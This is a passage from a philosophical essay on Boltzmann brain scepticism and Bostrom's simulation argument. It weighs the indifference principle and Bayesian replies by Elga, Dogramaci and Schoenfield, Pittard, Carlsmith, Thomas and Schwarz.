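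He then makes the cosmological evidence absurdly strong. In the model, the chance of having E in S falls from 0.1 to 10^−12, which makes being a Boltzmann brain in L a thousand times more probable than living in S. But suppose all the other ways you might be deceived, such as a conspiracy, a psychotic episode or alien scientists keeping your brain in a vat, have a combined prior of one in a million and would produce E one time in a hundred. Given E, their combined probability is then about 95%, and the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain is about 5%. As in the second pill case, you should think that something is badly wrong without being sure what.

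You would become confident that you were a Boltzmann brain only if E were vastly more likely on that hypothesis than on any other. Elga finds this implausible, but if it were true, you would have a stable reason for your belief, as in the first pill case. Your reason also seems stable under SIA, where the confidence comes from counting observers and doesn't depend on E.

This answers the charge that no stable belief is possible. It is less clear that it settles what you should believe, because in the pill cases you keep everything you knew before looking at the label, while someone who might be a Boltzmann brain has to question all of that too. Elga suggests in his draft that you treat your memory like an acquaintance you have stopped trusting: you reason from the fact that you seem to remember something, without accepting that the memory is true. This works well for a single memory. But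 when he asks what you should believe after setting aside nearly all your memories and all of science, he answers, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing."

### Accepting the brains but not being one

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, would happily believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains if physicists found strong evidence for it. They argue that this evidence wouldn't make you any more likely to be one. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem in the form

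P(brain given E) / P(ordinary given E) = [P(brain) / P(ordinary)] × [P(E given brain) / P(E given ordinary)].

Here "brain" means that you are a Boltzmann brain and "ordinary" that you are an ordinary observer. They assume that philosophers have already dealt with traditional scepticism, so the first ratio on the right is very small. If it were 1 to 100, the second ratio would have to be 100 to make the odds even. They argue that the second ratio is below 1. If your evidence is the character of your experience, it is less likely on the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, because a Boltzmann brain could have a far wider range of experiences than the particular coherent one you have. If your evidence is a fact about your surroundings, such as "there is an apple here", it is again less likely, because a Boltzmann brain will almost certainly have only empty space around it.

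They think people go wrong by assuming that if A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C. The evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and living in such a universe makes it more likely that you are one, but it doesn't follow that the evidence makes it more likely that you are one. Suppose a roulette ball has landed on 1 or 2. That makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and landing on 2 or 3 would make it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

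Carroll worries about Boltzmann brains that exactly duplicate your experience. Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that E makes it more likely that you are one of them. Seeing a cup of coffee likewise makes it more likely that you are hallucinating a cup of coffee, but not that you are hallucinating in general.

Their conclusion depends more on the small prior than on the likelihoods. In the model, L contains a trillion Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, enough to outweigh the 10^−9 chance of each having E. You therefore have to be confident that you would be an ordinary observer even in L. If you are 99% confident of that before seeing E, then E raises the probability of L to about 90%, as a cosmologist would expect, and the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain is about 10^−11. The indifference principle rules this out, because L contains about a thousand Boltzmann brains with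 E for every ordinary observer with E.

So they attack the indifference principle. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Under the principle, H makes it more likely that you are a Boltzmann brain. They also assume that if you are one, your evidence is random and can't make H probable. They prove from these two premises that H must have a probability below 1/2 even if you suppose you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses. That would be absurd, because a reliable observer ought to be able to survey some brains and find out whether H is true.

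Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, accepts the proof but rejects the premise about random evidence. He imagines a machine that samples 1,000 brains with orderly experiences and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. Suppose ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains a thousand to one among brains with orderly experiences. The chance that all 1,000 sampled brains are Boltzmann brains is then below 10^−3000, so a reliable observer would almost never see the machine display "1,000". A Boltzmann brain that seems to be looking at the machine sees a random number, so about one in 1,001 of them sees "1,000". Nearly everyone who sees "1,000" is therefore a Boltzmann brain, even though Boltzmann brains are rare.

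This makes H probable for anyone with that evidence, including a Boltzmann brain. The example undermines the proof because it uses the very kind of survey that was supposed to make the result absurd. It doesn't prove the indifference principle, and Pittard doesn't claim it does.

### When the evidence itself becomes suspect

Pittard agrees that you shouldn't conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But he thinks stopping there dismisses the problem too easily, because your evidence could mislead you in other ways. Suppose you seem to remember that cosmologists agree that their best models predict mostly Boltzmann brains. Either the prediction is true, or the cosmologists agree on it but are wrong, or they never agreed and you are mistaken about what they said. If the indifference principle is right, you can't stably believe the prediction, so you must divide most of your credence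 between the possibility that the scientists are wrong and the possibility that you are deceived.

The choice is easy at present because cosmology is unsettled and, as Pittard concedes, the evidence is too weak to put much pressure on anyone. But the stronger the evidence seems, the less likely it is that a whole community of competent scientists would find it if the prediction were false. If the evidence seemed as strong as that for other galaxies, he thinks it might be more reasonable to suspect a very realistic dream or a deceptive simulation.

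He compares this to collecting 100 coins from fountains, shops and the back of a sofa, tossing each once in an empty wood, and seeing them all land tails. You might reasonably suspect that you are dreaming before you accept that it happened by chance. Even if you initially thought it very unlikely that you were being deceived, the evidence could change your mind, because it was also extremely improbable if you weren't. In Elga's extreme case, the probability rose from one in a million to 95% for the same reason.

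Dogramaci and Schoenfield leave these other deceptions out of their calculation because they assume that each has a negligible probability. Pittard answers that a negligible prior can become a large probability after surprising evidence. But his argument depends on the indifference principle just as much as Carroll's does. Without it, you could believe the cosmologists, accept that Boltzmann brains exist and remain confident that you aren't one.

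### Limiting the cosmological model

Maggiani keeps the indifference principle and looks for a less alarming way in which cosmologists could be wrong. He proposes treating the standard model as an effective theory, one that is reliable only over a certain range of scales. For example, physicists can describe a table as a continuous solid. That description fails at around 0.1 nanometres, where the atoms become apparent, but it remains a good one at larger scales. Similarly, observations support the standard model over billions of years but give no direct support to its predictions for 10^(10^66) years from now.

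Some deeper theory would then describe the far future. The vacuum might decay early enough, or dark energy might grow stronger until it tears apart galaxies, atoms and finally space itself. Dark energy might also weaken and become attractive, so that the universe collapses. In each case the universe, or at least its present vacuum, ends before Boltzmann brains can dominate. Cosmologists could keep using the standard model unmodified, contrary to Carroll's advice. Maggiani also avoids the objection about nuclear war, since he doesn't give a theory a prior of zero just because it is cognitively unstable.

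However, limiting the model to the period we can test leaves open what happens afterwards. The standard model might hold forever, or a deeper theory might also predict Boltzmann brains. Maggiani argues that any one theory of this kind starts with a low prior and gains little from the evidence, but he recognises that together they might have a substantial probability. Under a rule like SSA, our orderly experience would count heavily against them. Without such a rule, he needs a low prior, though not zero, for every universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. He doesn't claim he can justify one, since that would require knowing something about the universe's physical make-up before observing it.

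## Which simulation hypotheses undermine their own evidence

Maggiani's reply works only because Boltzmann brains would form so far in the future. Simulated minds might exist much sooner. If later civilisations run enough detailed simulations of people like us, simulated people could outnumber everyone else while the stars are still shining.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, builds an argument on this possibility. He calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physics allows, and argues that at least one of three claims is true:

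1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument rests on a formula for f, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f = f_P·f_I·N / (f_P·f_I·N + 1).

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, a tenth of those are interested, and each interested one runs 1,000 simulations. Then f_P·f_I·N = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, so f = 0.5. With a million simulations each, f rises to about 0.999.

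The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations started out with about as many people as those that don't. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, imagines one civilisation of ten people that simulates its history 1,000 times, and another of a billion people that never simulates anyone. The formula gives f, the fraction of people who are simulated, as 500/501, but the true fraction is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author published a fix for this in 2011.

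Bostrom thinks N would be enormous, so f can stay well below 1 only if f_P or f_I is close to zero. He estimates that simulating a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, that comes to between 10^34 and 10^37 operations. (His printed range is ten times lower, apparently because of a multiplication error, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate tens of thousands of complete human histories every second.

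The last step goes from f, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, to your credence that you are one of them. Bostrom says that if f is x, and nothing you know bears on whether you are simulated, your credence should also be x. He compares this to a gene with no visible effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it, even though no two people have the same experiences. Bostrom's principle therefore covers far more than the exact duplicates that worry Carroll.

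### Evidence about the wrong computers

All these figures come from physics, neuroscience and engineering as we observe them. If we live in a simulation, we learned them by studying the simulation, but the relevant computer is the one running it, which nobody here has ever seen. This seems to be the same as the five-step argument, with computing power in place of dark energy.

Bostrom replies in his FAQ that at least one of the three claims holds whether or not we live in a simulation. If we do, claim 3 is more or less true. If we don't, our evidence describes the real world and the argument works. This reply defends the three-way conclusion, but it doesn't tell you how to divide your credence among the claims. In 2003 he suggested dividing it roughly evenly, and he now says only that living in a simulation has a "substantial probability".

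Carlsmith shows how much such a division can commit you to. Suppose you are 99% confident of Bostrom's figures for computing power, and you put the other 1% entirely on living in a simulation whose makers have quite different computers. You also think that if the figures are right, there is a one-third chance that you live in a simulation. Your total credence in a simulation is then 34%, and 33 of those 34 points come from cases where the figures are right about the simulators' world. So you are 97% confident that, if you live in a simulation, Bostrom's figures are right about its makers' computers, although you have had no contact with its makers. To lower that to 50%, you would have to cut the one-third chance to about 1%.

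### Faithful and degraded simulations

How much a simulation hypothesis undermines its own evidence depends on the simulation. If you are a Boltzmann brain, nobody ran the experiments you remember. If you live in a faithful simulation, somebody did set up the apparatus, see the needle move and write down the number, and was mistaken only about what the needle was made of. In a degraded simulation, there may have been no apparatus, and a program may have written the memory of it straight into your brain.

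The simulations that Bostrom describes have features of both. To save computing power, the simulators would leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody is about to look. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or rewind a few seconds and try again. Yet Bostrom also says that ordinary empirical study remains our best guide to the world the simulators made.

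He can hold both views if the shortcuts follow consistent rules. On the LessWrong page *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Yudkowsky points out that programmers already add detail only where it affects a result they care about. Simulators from a universe with quantum mechanics could reuse stored statistics about how proteins fold and still give physicists the right readings from a particle accelerator, so those physicists would learn the laws of their world correctly.

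Another commenter raised the harder case of problems whose answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Simulators can't fake these answers by approximating, so they have to do the computation or tamper with the minds of the people who check. Tampering undermines evidence far more than leaving out detail does, because if simulators can rewrite memories, your memory of an experiment is no better evidence than a Boltzmann brain's.

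Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks that anyone who takes simulations seriously must also take rewritten memories seriously. He says that simulators like the aliens in the film *Dark City*, who regularly replace people's memories, seem as likely as any other kind. So if Carroll's argument rules out Boltzmann brains, he thinks it should also rule out simulations, though he doesn't think it rules out either. The comparison works for simulations with edited memories. Extending it to all simulations would require knowing how often simulators edit memories, and Godfrey-Smith himself says that someone who doubts all their background knowledge has no basis for guessing what simulators want.

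Suppose a simulation gives its inhabitants perfectly accurate evidence about the physics of their own world but none about the computer that runs it. Its physicists correctly work out that their laws allow a planet-sized computer to perform 10^42 operations per second. The outer world has different laws, and its computers may be able to run a trillion simulations or only one. The physicists can accept that they live in a simulation and keep all their physics, but they lose any basis for estimating N, the number of simulations, in the outer world.

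People in a simulation might still predict that their descendants will run so many simulations that simulated people could be a majority whatever happens outside their simulation. But that prediction could fail even if their physics is right, because the simulators might stop the program when it needs too much computing power. Bostrom thinks most civilisations could therefore live in simulations and never run any of their own.

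Schwarz suggests in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026) that in a faithful simulation, our methods may work well for positive conclusions, such as that there are trees, and fail only for negative ones, such as that there is no further layer of reality. An argument that we live in a simulation would not undermine itself if it used only positive conclusions. Bostrom's figures for computing power are positive conclusions, but his argument works only if they are true of the simulators' world as well as ours. They would be true of both if the simulators had copied their own physics, as an accurate ancestor simulation would require.

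### Trusting the physics but not your hands

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of doubting his evidence selectively. He later summarised the objection on the LessWrong page as three claims that can't all be true:

- **Good evidence:** we have good evidence about the true physical limits of computation.
- **Impoverished evidence:** our evidence doesn't support anything that bears on whether we live in a simulation, such as the claim that we have physically real hands.
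- **Parity:** our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs good evidence to estimate N and impoverished evidence to apply his indifference principle, so he has to deny parity. Birch sees no good reason to deny it. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a government broadcast in which trusted scientists announce that the stars are real, that simulating human history with fake stars would take about 10^36 operations, and that they will one day run a billion such simulations. If you believe them about the number of operations, you should presumably also believe that the stars you see are real, which would mean you don't live in one of those simulations.

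Yudkowsky and a commenter called Benja replied on LessWrong that Bostrom only has to assume that, if we don't live in a simulation, our evidence about computers is good. Benja gave a calculation. Suppose you know that if you don't live in a simulation, 90% of people do. If 90% of people live in simulations, your credence that you do should be 0.9. If some other fraction do, you must be in a simulation, so your credence should be 1. Your overall credence is a weighted average of the two, so it should be at least 0.9.

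Birch answered that if 90% is the true figure, your evidence about it is accurate, which is much more likely if you don't live in a simulation. Your credence that you do could therefore reasonably be below 0.9. Benja replied that Bostrom's principle already takes your evidence into account, and that anyone who rejects it should name something that we observe and almost no simulated person does. For example, if you have red hair, the fact that 60% of people carry a gene that causes black hair shouldn't make you 60% confident that you carry it.

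Benja is right about where the disagreement lies, but that doesn't settle it. If your evidence includes the fact that you have physically real hands, you have evidence simulated people lack, even though they would insist they have it too.

Bostrom took up this question in a 2005 reply to the philosopher Brian Weatherson, quoted in Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2021). He argues that in a world where nearly everyone lives in a simulation, "illusions are ubiquitous", so people who know this shouldn't trust their senses about what they are made of. This gives him a reason to distrust the senses on that question while trusting them on others. The reasoning works well for faithful simulations, but less well for the simulations he describes that need less computing power. In those, the illusions extend to stars and electron microscopes, and the figures for computing power depend on the same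 science.

### Starting before the evidence

Carlsmith thinks these objections threaten only what he calls Type 1 simulation arguments. These start from our standard picture of the world, including the figures for computing power, and so risk undermining themselves. He prefers a Type 2 argument, which assumes nothing about computers. It only limits how confident you can be that most people with experiences broadly like yours live in simulations but you don't.

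If a world contains 999,999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, at most a millionth of your credence in that world can go to being unsimulated in it. If you give that world a 20% chance of existing, your credence that it exists and you are unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

The limit comes from the credences you should have before looking at your own life. Imagine a world with one real planet and a billion simulated ones, each with different people and different books. The books on your shelf were no more likely to appear on the real planet than on any particular simulated one, so seeing them can't show that you live on the real one. This holds even if your descendants' simulations will never reproduce your bookshelf exactly, because people on the simulated planets can say the same about the simulations they expect their own descendants to run.

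In another of Carlsmith's examples, a scientist in a white room is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her experiences. She should wonder whether she is one of them. Suppose the scanner that copies her experiences is slightly faulty and can't capture the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be strange if this reassured her, and stranger still if she started worrying again after finding a note saying somebody had fixed the scanner.

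This reasoning is hard to limit. Suppose our government announces that it will simulate only squid people with tentacles. You have hands, so you aren't one of them. But before you consider any evidence, a world where humans simulate squid people is no more likely than one where lions simulate humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid people. Carlsmith suspects that even here you can't confidently believe the government's whole story, though he finds this counterintuitive and would like a reason to stop the argument before it reaches this case.

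The Type 2 argument makes no claim about the simulators' computers, so you could learn that you live in a simulation without having to give up any of its premises. It does require treating real hands as no better evidence than the experience of having hands. It also leaves open how likely a simulation is. If you began with a 20% credence that most people like you live in simulations, you could keep that credence and conclude that you probably live in one if they do. But the 20% came from evidence about computers, so the earlier worry about that evidence applies again. You could instead cut the 20% to almost nothing, which Carlsmith compares to deciding that the scientist's button must be broken, and which faces the same difficulty as Carroll's prior of zero.

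### Supposing that you are not simulated

Thomas uses the evidence about computers only on the supposition that you don't live in a simulation, where he thinks it is safe because your science describes the real world. On that supposition, there is some chance that our descendants will run an enormous number of simulations of the 21st century, perhaps on a whim. He uses the indifference principle to prove that the odds that you live in a simulation are at least as high as the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, calculated on the same supposition. He counts only people to whom the world looks broadly as it does to you, and assumes that your other evidence makes no difference.

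For example, suppose that if you are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, and a 99% chance that there are no simulated people. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then ten million. If your total credence in being unsimulated is q, your credence in being unsimulated in a world with simulated people is 0.01q. Indifference requires your credence in being simulated in that world to be a billion times as high, or 10^7·q. Since your credences can't add up to more than 1, q can't be more than about one in ten million.

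You don't have to be confident that many simulations exist or trust evidence about an outer world you have never seen, which avoids much of the trouble that Bostrom's figures cause.

Carlsmith accepts the proof but would change the numbers in it. He imagines a world where simulations seem impossibly expensive, the government has promised never to run any, and an asteroid is about to hit Earth. Expert forecasters still see a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will run a billion billion simulations of the present. The expected ratio is then a billion, which would make you almost certain that you live in a simulation.

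He answers that the forecasters made their estimate without considering simulation arguments. In the simpler example, you could reassign the original 1% probability to living in a simulation and leave the other 99% unchanged. The expected ratio, given that you are unsimulated, then drops to about 0.01, which matches the 1 to 99 odds that you are simulated. Thomas's proof shows that these numbers must be consistent, but not which of them you should adjust.

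Thomas has a different worry, that simulators would have little reason to build a universe as vast and mostly lifeless as ours seems to be. If what you know about the universe is a thousand times more likely for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one, odds of ten million to one that you are simulated fall to ten thousand to one.

He also questions Bostrom's claim that if we started running ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one. Suppose the real world runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. If you find simulations running in your world, it must be one of the other 101, so the chance that yours is the real world rises from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101. You probably still live in a simulation, but the discovery has made that slightly less likely.

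### Ruling the scenarios out in advance

Schwarz rejects the indifference principle that all these arguments use. He holds that scenarios in which our empirical methods fail deserve negligible credence from the start. Your observations don't rule out that the world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that you are Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating your present life. The past is a bad guide to the future in at least as many possible worlds as it is a good one, so anyone who learns from experience already gives the misleading worlds much less weight.

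He uses Boltzmann brains to show what indifference would cost. Let Physics stand for everything we think we know about the physical world, and B for the claim that you are a Boltzmann brain. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Physics) = P(Physics given B) × P(B) / P(B given Physics).

Physics includes the fact that we live on a planet, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains (B), so P(Physics given B) is zero. If indifference makes P(B given Physics) high, then P(Physics) must be zero. We have to give up either indifference or science, and Schwarz gives up indifference. He says the simulation argument fails for the same reason.

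Carroll gives a low prior to worlds that contain deceived observers, while Schwarz gives one only to the possibility that you are such an observer. Schwarz can therefore believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and he avoids Elga's objection about nuclear war.

When asked whether this is question-begging against someone who thinks we live in a simulation, Schwarz answers, "Of course it is", and says that we shouldn't try to meet sceptics on their own ground. That is a fair reply to someone who gives no reason for their doubts. It is less convincing for the scientist in the white room, because her plan to press the button gives her a reason to doubt. The billion people the button creates will all be confident and wrong if they follow Schwarz's rule.

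Schwarz concedes that believing in a faithful simulation on empirical grounds may not be unstable. He objects to it because we shouldn't add layers of reality without need. Similarly, he doesn't take seriously the possibility that undetectable angels fill the café where he is sitting.
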